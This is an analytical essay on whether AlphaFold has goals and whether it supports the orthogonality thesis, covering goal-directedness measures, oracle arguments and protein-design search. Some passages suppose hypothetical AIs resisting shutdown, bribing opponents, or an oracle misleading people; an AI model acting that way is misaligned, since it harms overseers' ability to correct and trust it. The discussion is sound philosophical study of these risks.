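For "the answer is correct", U is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As β grows, the model's probability of giving the right answer approaches 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. MEG is therefore 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum. For "the protein is a helix", U is the same whichever answer the predictor gives. The model gives each answer a probability of one half whatever β is, which is no better than a random guess, so MEG is 0. The predictor can affect whether its answer is "helix", but it gives that answer only half the time, so assuming that saying "helix" is its goal doesn't help us predict its answers either.

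The predictor in this example must get the maximum score because the calculation is the same as for the mouse and the cheese, with helix and sheet in place of left and right, and being correct in place of getting the cheese. A table with two entries would also score 0.69.

A score of zero doesn't show that the predictor is indifferent to helices. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine the mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every way of moving is equally good for getting cheese, so even a mouse that badly wanted cheese could score no higher than zero. Similarly, a football fan at home scores zero for the goal of her team winning, because she can't affect the match.

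A predictor can also get the maximum score for more than one goal. Suppose a biologist uses each answer to design a drug, which works with probability 0.9 if the answer was right and 0.5 if it was wrong. Always answering correctly is then the only policy that gives the drug the best chance of working, so the predictor also scores 0.69 for making the drug work, although it has no information about drugs. It would get the same score for getting the biologist promoted, if correct answers made that more likely.

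The predictor would even score 0.69 for any outcome that correct answers made less likely, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a system can score as highly for minimizing a utility function as for maximizing it, and they suggest a version of MEG that gives the first case a negative score. They leave out the sign for simplicity, and note that the unsigned score fits the intuitive idea of measuring how likely it is that a system's performance is an accident. But nobody thinks AlphaFold's accuracy is an accident. The serious alternative to its having a goal is that training shaped it to turn sequences into structures, and comparing it with random guessing doesn't test that explanation.

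AlphaFold's MEG could be very large just because it has so many possible outputs, which wouldn't show that it strongly wants the right one. The maximum MEG is the natural logarithm of the number of possible outputs. On the classic estimate that a chain of 100 amino acids has 3¹⁰⁰ arrangements, the maximum would be about 110, compared with 0.69 for two possible outputs.

MacDermott and colleagues warn that any system without randomness has maximal MEG for its own outputs if we allow enough utility functions, so they think scoring a language model on the text it produces would be pointless. Scoring a predictor on whether its answer is correct comes close to this, because correctness just follows from the answer and the protein, whereas a mouse's move causes a further event when it leads to the mouse eating cheese. We could instead use a real event, such as a referee pressing a green button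 after each correct answer. The predictor would then score 0.69 with a referee and zero without one, although it would be doing exactly the same thing.

### What adapts when the scoring changes

Kenton and colleagues define agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Their example is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. It blocks the pipe as well as any agent could, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

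To test for this, they add a "mechanism" to each node in the causal graph, which specifies how that node depends on its causes. In their version of the mouse example, the mouse is on ice and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. An experimenter then changes the cheese's mechanism so that the cheese is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn this. If the mouse starts going left, its policy depends on where the cheese tends to be.

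The experimenter also has to check that the mouse changes its policy because of what its moves lead to. If its moves no longer affected whether it got cheese, a mouse that was really seeking cheese would stop responding to changes in where the cheese was. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm uses experiments like these to find which nodes are decisions and which are utilities, so nobody has to assume in advance that there is an agent.

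We can do the same with the helix predictor by reversing its scoring rule, so that it gets a point for calling a helix a sheet. If we do this after training, the network keeps giving the true answer, which now scores nothing. It doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. Kenton and colleagues say a thermostat isn't an agent for the same reason. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. They also say that most trained reinforcement learning policies aren't agents once their weights are frozen. Butlin, by contrast, counts a frozen game-playing system as an agent because of how it learned.

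If we reverse the scoring rule before training, the training program will adjust the weights until the network predicts sheets where there are helices. The network combined with its training loop does adapt, so the combination counts as an agent whose utility is the score. Kenton and colleagues similarly count a thermostat as an agent if we include its designers, who would have built it differently for a different heater. This is a more precise version of the suggestion that, if anything aims at AlphaFold's low loss, the whole training process does.

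Predictors can therefore be agents on this definition. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a reinforcement learning system has a "critic", which predicts how much reward each action will bring and is trained to minimise the squared error of its predictions. Their algorithm labels the critic's prediction as a decision and the negative of its squared error as a utility.

Frozen weights don't settle the question either. A student who gets £1 for every answer marked correct will swap her answers if she hears that the examiner has mixed up the columns. A language model with frozen weights might also swap its answers if its prompt described the mix-up. AlphaFold has no input that could contain information about how anyone scores its structures, so it couldn't adapt in this way.

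MEG does not distinguish the network alone from the network with its training loop. The frozen predictor gets 0.69 for both the original scoring rule and the reversed one. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the situations a system meets, and they suggest that experiments like Kenton and colleagues' might help separate real goals from spurious ones. But they find that method arbitrary, because someone has to decide which variables are mechanisms. They show that its algorithm can find an agent in one drawing of the mouse example and none in another, even though both represent essentially the same causal model.

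### Agents and devices

MEG compares a goal with random behaviour, but for AlphaFold a better comparison would be with a fixed rule. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make this comparison. A "device", in their terms, turns inputs into outputs by a rule, while an "agent" chooses outputs that do well by some utility function. They start with even odds between the two and then apply Bayes' rule:

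P(agent, given the behaviour) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, and D is its probability if the system is a device. In one test, a triangle moved around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, D was much larger than A. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, A was roughly 940 times D.

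Suppose the helix predictor has correctly named ten helices and ten sheets. Under Orseau and colleagues' formulas, the device could have a separate habit for each type of protein, with neither habit known in advance. The probability of ten "helix" answers in a row is then 1/11, as is the probability of ten "sheet" answers, so D is 1/121. The agent has the single goal of answering correctly and an unknown error rate, so A is 1/21. The probability that the predictor is an agent is therefore 121/142, or about 85%.

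This result depends on which rules we allow a device to have. If a device can follow the single rule "name the protein's type", with an unknown error rate, then D is also 1/21 and the odds are even. The behaviour then can't favour either description, because a system that wants to name the type gives the same answers as one that just names it.

Orseau and colleagues think that even a purely reactive system can strongly invite the intentional stance. Their example is AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go at a high level without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would take a long list of weights, but it is easy to say that it wants to win. AlphaFold's weights would make a long list too, but it also has a short description that doesn't mention wanting, which is that it outputs the structure a protein has. This weakens the case for taking the intentional stance toward AlphaFold.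 In Go, the only equally short rule for choosing a good move is to choose the one that is best for winning.

Kenton and colleagues object that this approach considers only what a system actually does, so it could mistake the rock in their example for an agent. They also think the approach works badly when a system has very few possible behaviours, as the helix predictor does.

### Whether the verdict is objective

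Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. One reason they give is that goals can differ in fine detail. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin, and an easy win would fit both. The same problem arises with AlphaFold, since matching the real protein and matching the archive usually require the same output. A formula can compare the goals we think of, but it can't distinguish goals that would lead to the same behaviour in every case we test.

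Researchers could also look inside the system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* argues that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good objectives as systems become more capable, because behaving well can serve other ends. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside will help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is fairly weak evidence, because networks that do the same thing can have very different weights. It doesn't rule out finding an energy-like quantity in AlphaFold's activity while it runs, or learning something by altering that activity.

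*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) objects more generally that whether something is an agent depends on arbitrary choices. We have to choose where the system ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as causing its actions, what counts as pursuing a goal, and which changes count as adapting.

Kenton and colleagues accept a version of this. In their example, a designer's blueprint determines how a thermometer is built, and so whether its readings are correct. If the graph includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the readings, their algorithm labels the blueprint as the decision and correct readings as the utility. If the graph omits the blueprint, the algorithm labels the thermometer as the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. The same would happen with AlphaFold if we left its training out of the graph but still let the network vary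 with the scoring rule. The network would then seem to adapt to the rule, although the training program had adapted it.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if agency depends on an observer's frame of reference, it is no longer an objective feature of a system. It proposes that genuine agency depends on how a system processes information and arises only in the highest of three classes of processing.

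The choice of boundary doesn't seem to make agency subjective, though. A parked car can't avoid a pedestrian and a car with a driver can, but these are facts about two different systems. Similarly, AlphaFold's network doesn't adapt to a new scoring rule, but the network and its training program together do. People who ask whether AlphaFold has a goal usually mean the network that biologists use, which runs without the training program.

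## Can AlphaFold prove that intelligence and goals are independent?

To prove the orthogonality thesis by example, a real system must have both a level of intelligence and a final goal. Someone who thinks AlphaFold has both could argue like this:

1. AlphaFold predicts protein structures better than scientists can without it, so it is highly intelligent.
2. AlphaFold's objective is to produce accurate structures. Its engineers could have chosen another objective, and this one has nothing to do with morality.
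3. Therefore, high intelligence can go with an arbitrary, amoral goal.
4. Engineers can train the same kind of network on almost any other objective.
5. Therefore, high intelligence can go with almost any goal.

This argument is a reconstruction, as there appears to be no well-known version that uses AlphaFold. People who defend the thesis by pointing to narrow systems tend to choose chess computers. The forum comment *The orthogonality question is an engineering question* does cite protein-folding models, but as evidence against orthogonality. It asks whether engineers could realistically build a general intelligence with a given narrow goal. Because protein-folding models "only fold proteins" and chess engines model nothing beyond the board, the comment counts both as evidence, usually weak, that engineers could not. This evidence is very weak for AlphaFold, because nobody was trying to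 make it general.

AlphaFold proves that a machine can be extremely good at a hard intellectual task without caring about anyone. This refutes one common idea about intelligence, but it falls well short of proving the orthogonality thesis.

### Whether AlphaFold has both an intelligence level and a goal

It is doubtful that AlphaFold's accuracy makes it highly intelligent. On Bostrom's fuller definition, it has only one part of intelligence, and only for one kind of question. Armstrong reserves "superhuman AI" for a system that would beat the best human at all or almost all tasks, including writing novels and running companies. A defender of the argument could reply that the thesis covers every level of intelligence, so AlphaFold could count as an example of a less intelligent system. But then the conclusion would no longer be about high intelligence, and few people doubt that a fairly unintelligent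 system can have an amoral goal.

The word "objective" causes more trouble. The engineers' objective was accurate structures, and the training loss roughly measured progress towards it. The argument works only if accuracy is also AlphaFold's own final goal, and on most accounts AlphaFold has no goal. If so, it can't show that intelligence and goals combine freely, because it isn't an example of intelligence combined with a goal.

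Even if AlphaFold has the goal of being accurate, it doesn't have the combination of intelligence and goal that the argument needs. AlphaFold never has to work out how to achieve anything, so it has almost no intelligence on Bostrom's shorter definition. It would show only that a system with almost no skill at finding ways to achieve things can have the goal of accuracy.

Accuracy would also have to be both the measure of AlphaFold's intelligence and its goal. The thesis is that intelligence and goals can vary separately, so a good example should have an ability that we could recognise even if its goal were different. A chess master who loses to a child on purpose still has her skill, and another strong player might recognise it from how carefully she loses.

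Ability and goal are hard to separate like this in AlphaFold. If the engineers had mirrored every structure in the training data, along with the amino acid shapes they built into the network, the network would have learned just as much about proteins, but its predictions would all have the wrong handedness and would score badly at CASP. Anyone who noticed could recover good predictions by flipping the coordinates. It is simpler to say that the engineers changed what this network outputs than to say that it has AlphaFold's intelligence and a different goal.

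### Training one network on many targets

Engineers can train similar networks to predict many different things, so it may seem that they can give a network almost any goal. This is true of some designs, such as one Armstrong describes, in which an AI chooses between actions using a utility function written into its program. He says the orthogonality thesis would be trivially true for that design, because a programmer could replace the function with any other. The training targets of a network like AlphaFold seem replaceable in the same way.

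Armstrong's imagined AI uses its utility function every time it acts, so replacing the function gives it new reasons to choose one action over another. A trained network, by contrast, doesn't use its training targets when it makes predictions. Two networks trained on the same weather maps, one to predict tomorrow's temperature in Paris and the other to predict rainfall in Oslo, will give different answers, but that difference is no reason to think either network has a goal.

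Even if both networks had a goal, it might be the same one. A clerk who moves from the train desk to the bus desk gives different answers, but she might still want the same thing as before, such as to answer correctly. Likewise, the protein network and the rain network might both just want to predict correctly. Training networks on a thousand different targets could then produce a thousand networks with the same goal.

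### Programs that choose moves

Chess programs are better examples because they choose moves based on what those moves lead to. A typical program examines its own moves and the opponent's possible replies, then scores each resulting position by how good it is for the program. Suppose it can play move A or move B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The resulting positions score 3 and 1 after A, and 2 and −4 after B. The program scores each move as if the opponent will choose the reply that is worse for the program, so A scores 1 and B scores −4, and it plays A.

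Now suppose a programmer reverses the goal, so that each player is trying to lose. The program now looks for low scores and assumes its opponent will aim for high ones. It therefore values A at 3 and B at 2, and plays B because lower is now better. The programmer has not changed how the program searches. Unless it relies on shortcuts that only help with winning, the program should be about as good at losing as it was at winning.

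The 2018 version of AlphaFold adjusted each structure to lower a score. If someone reversed the sign of that score, the same procedure would look for shapes that fitted the predicted distances as badly as possible. The same skill at finding means could then serve two opposite goals, which is the kind of variation that the orthogonality thesis describes. Once trained, AlphaFold 2 has no known component that would allow a similar change. The 2018 version is therefore a better example of the thesis than its much more accurate successor, although it is debatable whether lowering a score is enough for having a goal.

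In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) also use chess computers to illustrate the thesis, but they keep the goal fixed. Some chess computers are far stronger than others, but all aim to win. Adding programs that aim to lose gives us several levels of skill combined with two goals. These examples cover only a tiny part of Bostrom's graph, and it's unclear whether AlphaFold provides any point on it.

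AlphaZero, another DeepMind system, used a single algorithm to master chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. But it trained a separate network for each game, so each network has a narrow skill, and the chess network can't play Go. We could also describe all three networks as having the goal of winning whatever game they are playing. Still, each network learned which moves lead to wins, and AlphaZero searches ahead when it plays, so it is a much better candidate for having a goal than AlphaFold is.

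People, unlike these programs, have general intelligence. Armstrong begins his case for the thesis with scientists and mathematicians, whose ethics, he says, "have been all over the map." He describes Darwin as very humanitarian and Newton as vindictive, and his examples of evil behaviour include Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who killed people with homemade bombs. Armstrong takes such cases only as a hint, and we can't learn from them about minds much more intelligent than ours or about goals that no human has had. But Kaczynski is a better example than AlphaFold of high intelligence combined with bad goals.

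### Cognitive performance without moral concern

Armstrong quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. The question comes from *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, a forum thread that collected arguments on both sides. The best chess programs play far better than any human and have shown no concern for the hungry, which counts against the claim that any gain in cognitive performance brings some moral concern.

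AlphaFold is just as good a counterexample to the claim that better performance always brings moral concern. It far outperformed earlier methods, and nobody thinks that this gave it any moral concern. It doesn't matter here whether AlphaFold has a goal, because a counterexample only has to perform better and have no moral concern.

But few philosophers would defend such a sweeping claim. The usual view is that moral concern comes with general intelligence, or with some particular part of it. For example, one commenter in the online discussion of Armstrong's draft paper linked moral concern to the ability to do philosophy. The commenter suggested that philosophers tend to dislike arbitrariness, so "the ultimate philosopher" might conclude that every goal is arbitrary except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain. A chess computer can't do philosophy, so its lack of concern for the hungry is no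 evidence against this view.

This seems a fair reply to the chess question. Armstrong's own definition of AI also excludes chess computers, because it requires general ability. The question is still useful because, to answer it, people who expect intelligence to bring morality have to say which abilities they think would do so. Armstrong makes a similar point about wording. He says it sounds plausible that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all "superefficient algorithms" designed by humans would accomplish the same task.

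Nobody expects the trigger of a cruise missile to prevent an explosion because people will die, but he also asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave the same way. We can't answer this by looking at cruise missiles, however well they work, or at AlphaFold, because the question is whether a much more intelligent weapon would behave differently.

One participant in the forum thread describes several conversations about a machine that would check all possible actions and mechanically choose the one that produced the most paperclips. The other person would object that this machine was not truly intelligent, then concede that it could be very dangerous because it was "super-efficient". The participant concluded that they disagreed only about a word. But the concession was about an imagined machine that chooses actions, which AlphaFold doesn't do.

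### General and instrumental intelligence

Müller and Cannon think the disagreement is about more than a word. As they reconstruct it, the standard argument that AI poses an existential risk has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both premises but think each requires a different sense of "intelligence". The first requires general intelligence, the broad kind that people have, and the second requires instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. If they are right, it doesn't follow from the two premises that AI poses an existential risk.

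Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and she may decide to lose the battle in order to win the war. Müller and Cannon liken superhuman game-playing systems such as AlphaGo and AlphaZero to the soldier. A chess program optimises its play on 64 squares but has no information about its power supply or its opponent, so it can't act outside the game and become dangerous. AlphaFold is more like the soldier's map than the soldier, because it doesn't have to find ways to carry out orders.

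Müller and Cannon then imagine AlphaGo+++, a much more powerful Go player that can think about things outside the game. On the standard account, it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent. But it supposedly could not realise that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They ask why an AI that can think widely enough to be dangerous would never question its goal. People do question their goals, and sometimes change them and act on the new ones.

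Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that we should regard all intelligence as instrumental until someone gives a clear example of a kind that serves no goal. He agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal, since otherwise it would lack an ability that humans have. But he thinks that reflection would rarely lead it to change the goal. An AI that wants paperclips can judge another goal, such as preserving ecosystems, only by how many paperclips would result from adopting it, and it will usually get more by keeping its present goal.

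A paperclip maximiser might change its goal under pressure. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI kidnaps it and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If the maximiser agrees, its captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. The maximiser expects more paperclips if it agrees, so it rewrites its goal. Häggström counts even this change as instrumental, because the maximiser makes it to get more paperclips.

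He answers the charge of arbitrariness by distinguishing the ability to consider a claim from the ability to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether killing everyone has negative utility. But if "negative utility" means winning fewer games of Go, and killing everyone would not change how many games the player wins, the claim is false. Greater intelligence would make the player less likely to accept it, just as greater intelligence makes people less likely to believe the moon is made of green cheese.

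This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but it assumes that only the AI's goal determines what counts as "better" or "worse". Häggström accepts that he could be wrong about this, because there might be an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and that would motivate any agent who did. He calls this combination of views the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it, but he concedes that most of his reasoning about the paperclip maximiser would fail if it were true. He also admits that his defence is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible.

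The two sides also disagree about why people can revise their goals. Müller and Cannon treat this ability as part of general intelligence. Häggström suggests that it may come from confusion, because we don't know clearly what our final goals are, or even whether we have any. People's changes of mind don't obviously favour either explanation.

A system that could ask whether its goal was worth pursuing, and kept it anyway, would be more informative. AlphaFold and AlphaZero keep doing what their engineers trained them to do, but neither can consider doing anything else, so their steadiness doesn't support Häggström. He also describes Armstrong's suggestion that we think of an AI's changing goals as a path through the space of possible goals. The orthogonality thesis implies that such paths could end almost anywhere, while the Tall Order implies that they would all end at the objectively correct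 morality. AlphaFold can't help us decide between these views because it never starts along such a path.

### The view that intelligence depends on values

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that intelligence and values are more closely connected. It claims that intelligence can't work in the real world without values, because an agent needs them to judge which possibilities are worth considering. Its simple example is chess. With about 30 possible moves at each turn and 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences of moves, far too many for any computer to check. If the paper is right, nobody could build the forum participant's paperclip machine, which goes through every possible action.

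Evolution gave living things shortcuts. An animal spits out a bitter berry without working out what would happen if it swallowed it. The paper calls such mechanisms "vicarious selectors", because they reject bad options before natural selection can eliminate the animals that choose them. It argues that evolved intelligence is therefore "inherently value-laden". On this view, language models have no inherent values, but they absorb human values along with the knowledge in human writing. The paper concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them, because the same training gives them both knowledge and values.

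AlphaFold is a useful test of this view because it also has far too many possibilities to check. It avoids checking them by using patterns it learned from known structures and related sequences, without any human writing about right and wrong. So, at least within one narrow field, a system can handle an enormous number of possibilities without absorbing any moral values.

This may be consistent with the paper, which accepts that extra computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems, such as chess and theorem proving. The paper also defines values broadly, as systematic preferences, so AlphaFold's tendency to produce protein-like shapes may count as a value. But then the claim that intelligence depends on values would tell us little about final goals, because AlphaFold can favour some shapes over others without pursuing anything for its own sake.

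The argument is stronger for agents that have to deal with the whole world, where there is no archive of correct answers to learn from. Such an agent probably does need a general sense of what is relevant, but relevance depends on the agent's goals. An agent that wanted paperclips might pay close attention to wire and electricity while ignoring poetry. The argument shows that an intelligent agent needs some way to narrow down its options, but it doesn't show that the agent needs human values.

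Language models are also a less clear case than the paper suggests. It says there is zero probability that a language model would propose making paperclips out of people, because nothing in its training would make the idea plausible. Yet the paper also warns that users may ask for help making bombs or breaking into computers, and may get around the safeguards. If the same network can help both a doctor and a bomb-maker, its knowledge doesn't guarantee that it will act on the values it learned during the same training.

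The forum post *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes the more limited claim that selection among agents that compete and improve themselves favours goals that involve becoming more intelligent and keeping options open. According to the post, we shouldn't expect this to lead to human morality. The claim about selection could be true without contradicting the orthogonality thesis, which Yudkowsky describes as being about the "logical design space" of possible agents. A paperclip maximiser could be possible even if it would usually lose to its competitors.

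Another post, *orthogonality is expensive*, argues that full generality takes too much computation to be practical, so a complete separation between goals and abilities is one end of a trade-off. A specialised system can save computation by learning patterns that recur. AlphaFold fits this description well, since it predicts structures quickly by using patterns it learned in training for that one kind of question. But that training left no obvious place to insert a different goal, whereas a programmer can insert one in a chess program that searches for moves.

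## Can a predictor without goals still support the thesis as part of an agent?

AlphaFold could help a system that has goals even if it has none itself, just as a tide table helps a captain who wants to leave harbour. Armstrong bases one of his arguments for the orthogonality thesis on combining a predictor with an agent in this way. If the argument works, a predictor without goals can support the thesis even though it isn't an example of it.

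### The oracle argument

An oracle, in Armstrong's sense, is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers people's questions about the world, including what would probably happen if they adopted a certain policy. His argument goes like this:

1. Engineers build an oracle.
2. They also build an agent of roughly human intelligence that has some goal G.
3. When the agent has a decision to make, it asks the oracle what each available action would lead to.
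4. The agent takes the action whose results are best for G.
5. The agent and the oracle together therefore make up a superintelligent AI with goal G.

In symbols, the pair chooses the action *a* with the highest value of G(O(a)), where O(a) is the oracle's forecast for that action and G gives the forecast a score. Suppose an agent has to decide what to do with a warehouse for a year, and the oracle makes these forecasts:

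| Action | Paperclips gained | Meals served |
|---|---|---|
| Open a wire factory | 9 million | 0 |
| Open a canteen | 0 | 400,000 |
| Rent out the warehouse and spend the rent on paperclips | 12 million | 0 |

An agent that wanted paperclips might have opened the factory if it had decided alone, but with the oracle's forecasts it rents out the warehouse instead. Given the same forecasts, an agent that wanted to feed people would open the canteen.

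One oracle could support the thesis much more than a single intelligent agent could, because the oracle's forecasts don't depend on the goal G. If there is a modestly intelligent agent for nearly every goal, connecting each agent to the same oracle would produce a superintelligent system for nearly every goal.

Armstrong also states the argument in reverse. If the thesis is false, he says, it must be impossible to build an oracle. He finds this hard to believe because any superintelligence has to predict the results of its own actions. Someone who denies the thesis would have to say that only systems with certain goals can have this ability to predict, and that they would lose it if their goals changed.

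A critic could accept that conclusion but doubt that a general oracle without goals is possible. If great intelligence brings goals of its own, an oracle able to answer any question might care what people did with its answers, and might mislead them. AlphaFold is some evidence against this, since its input doesn't include who is asking or why. But it answers only one kind of question, and the critic's worry is about a system that could answer nearly all of them. AlphaFold therefore makes a general oracle without goals somewhat more plausible, but doesn't prove that one is possible.

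### A paperclip maximiser made of factual questions

Yudkowsky gives a related argument that doesn't need two separate machines. It starts from Hume's distinction between statements about what is and what ought to be. We can find out whether it is sunny without deciding whether it would be better to go outside. Yudkowsky suggests that a paperclip maximiser could work by answering only factual questions. It would work out how many paperclips a given action would produce and which action would produce a large number of them, then carry out that action.

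Such a machine wouldn't need to believe that paperclips are good. It also wouldn't disagree with people about the value of human life, because it would never consider the question. This is a problem for anyone who expects a clever enough maximiser to realise that other things matter more than paperclips. Even if other things do matter more, each action would still produce the same number of paperclips, so the machine's answers would not change.

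However, finding a good action is often much harder than predicting the results of one. If an oracle only makes predictions, the agent has to come up with the options itself, and an agent of ordinary intelligence might never think of renting out the warehouse. Together they would be superb at judging the plans the agent came up with, but no better than a person at inventing plans. An oracle that also suggested the best action would solve this problem, but it would be reasoning from ends to means, so it would no longer be just a predictor.

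AlphaFold only makes predictions, but a simple program can make up for this by trying a great many options and getting a prediction for each one, as protein designers do.

### Protein design with a structure predictor

Biologists usually give a predictor a sequence and want to know its structure. A protein designer instead knows what she wants the protein to do and needs a sequence that will do it. There are 20 standard amino acids, so a chain of 100 has 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible sequences. DeepMind did not intend AlphaFold for design, as *AlphaFold two years on* points out, but researchers have built it into many design programs.

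One of the methods is called hallucination. In *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021) used trRosetta, a network that predicts the distances between amino acids, as the 2018 version of AlphaFold did. They gave it random sequences of 100 amino acids. Such sequences almost never fold into a definite shape, and the network's predictions for them were blurry, with the probability spread over many distances. A search program then altered the sequences to make the predictions sharper.

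The program measured sharpness by how far each prediction was from a background prediction, which reflects only what is typical of proteins in general:

sharpness = sum over all distances of p × log(p / q)

Here *p* is the network's probability for a distance and *q* is the background probability. If there were only four possible distances, each with a background probability of 25%, a blurry prediction of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% would score 0.02, and a sharp one of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% would score 1.22.

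At each step, the program changed one amino acid at random and had the network make a new prediction. It kept every change that improved the score and some that made it worse, with probability exp(−*d* / *T*), where *d* is the size of the drop and *T* is a "temperature" that falls during the search. A change that lowers the score by 0.2 has a 13.5% chance of being kept when *T* is 0.1, but only about one chance in 22,000 when *T* is 0.02. The search can therefore leave a dead end early on and settle on a sequence later.

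After about 20,000 steps, the predictions were usually at least as sharp as those for natural proteins. Anishchenko and colleagues generated 2,000 sequences this way and had bacteria make 129 of the proteins. They could purify 27 of these as single proteins or small groups, and measurements with polarised light were consistent with the predicted structures. They worked out three structures in detail, one after altering the protein's surface. The average errors were between about 1.8 and 3.7 Å, so the proteins had roughly the predicted shapes.

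BindCraft, which Pacesa and colleagues published in 2025, uses AlphaFold 2 to design proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. It calculates how a change at each position in the sequence would affect the design's score, rather than trying random changes. Engineers use the same kind of calculation to adjust AlphaFold's weights during training, but BindCraft keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the protein.

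According to *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design*, BindCraft works in three steps. It first finds a sequence for which AlphaFold confidently predicts a good fit with the target. Another network then redesigns the parts of the protein that don't touch the target, to make it easier to produce and dissolve. Finally, BindCraft checks each design with a version of AlphaFold trained only on single proteins, and discards those that fail this check or several others.

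The developers first tried BindCraft on PD-L1, their laboratory's usual test protein. Seven of the first nine designs attached to it, and they recall in *Behind the Paper* that none of them believed the result at first. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* gives BindCraft's reported success rates as 10% to 100%, depending on the target. Older methods generally succeeded less than 1% of the time, according to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*. The comparison is rough because the targets differ, but that difference probably doesn't explain such a large improvement.

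### New targets for the same predictor

Protein designers can change what they search for without retraining the predictor. *De novo design of luciferases using deep learning* describes a search for light-producing enzymes that again used trRosetta. The researchers kept the score for confident predictions and added one for the geometry of a particular protein family. *Carving out a Glycoside Hydrolase Active Site* used the same network with a score for reproducing the working part of a different enzyme. Designers have also used AlphaFold 2 to search for both symmetrical rings and proteins that attach to a target.

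*BAGEL* (Lála, Al-Saffar and Angioletti-Uberti, 2025) introduces a design program of the same name that explicitly separates the predictor from the goal. The user chooses a predictor, called an "oracle" in the program, and writes a list of scores that define the target. A third component searches for sequences. If the user wants a protein that attaches to one molecule but not to a similar one, the predictor does the same calculation for both, but a prediction of close contact counts in a design's favour for the first molecule and against it for the second.

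This is much closer to what the orthogonality thesis describes than training a new network for each task, because users can give the search program a different goal. Still, the program must be able to calculate every target from a sequence or a prediction about it. Protein design is therefore good evidence that one narrow skill can serve many ends, but much weaker evidence that general intelligence can.

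### Structures and the consequences of actions

Armstrong's oracle predicts the consequences of actions, whereas AlphaFold predicts structures. AlphaFold's predictions can serve as the oracle's forecasts in protein design only because the action is making a protein with a certain sequence, and the protein's shape is one consequence. Other consequences also matter, such as whether the proteins stick together. Many of Anishchenko and colleagues' proteins did so, in pairs or larger groups, although the network had modelled each one alone. AlphaFold also can't predict whether a protein will be cheap to make or whether anyone will buy it.

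An agent also needs to know what would happen if it did something unusual. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) altered the sequences of 200 proteins and used AlphaFold 3 to predict their structures. They changed up to 40% of the amino acids, sometimes choosing changes that should make the protein unstable, but the predicted structures stayed the same. An agent that relied on AlphaFold 3 to predict the effects of these changes would often be wrong.

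AlphaFold may be more responsive to changes in sequence when designers use it. A newly invented protein has no relatives, so there is no alignment to guide the prediction. Li, Vlachos and Bryant (2025) say in *Design of linear and cyclic peptide binders from protein sequence information* that a single changed amino acid can have a large effect on the result when there is no alignment. BindCraft's success also suggests that AlphaFold's predictions for new sequences are often good enough to be useful.

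World models, which are networks that predict how a scene will change, for example from video, are a closer match for Armstrong's oracle. A robot can use one to compare possible movements before making any. In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) use the slopes of a world model's predictions to find good plans, much as BindCraft uses the slopes of AlphaFold's. They report solving control tasks that take many steps, but say planning with world models is hard because there are many possible plans and little structure to guide the search. Better predictions alone wouldn't remove that difficulty.

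### Searches that find the predictor's mistakes

A predictor can be accurate on ordinary questions and still mislead an agent that searches for the best possible answer. Suppose the agent searches a million sequences, of which ten would work. The predictor labels all ten as working, but it also wrongly labels one in 10,000 of the others as working. It classifies 99.99% of the sequences correctly, yet only ten of the roughly 110 it labels as working would work. A real search can do worse, because it moves towards high-scoring sequences, and the predictor can wrongly give a bad sequence a very high score.

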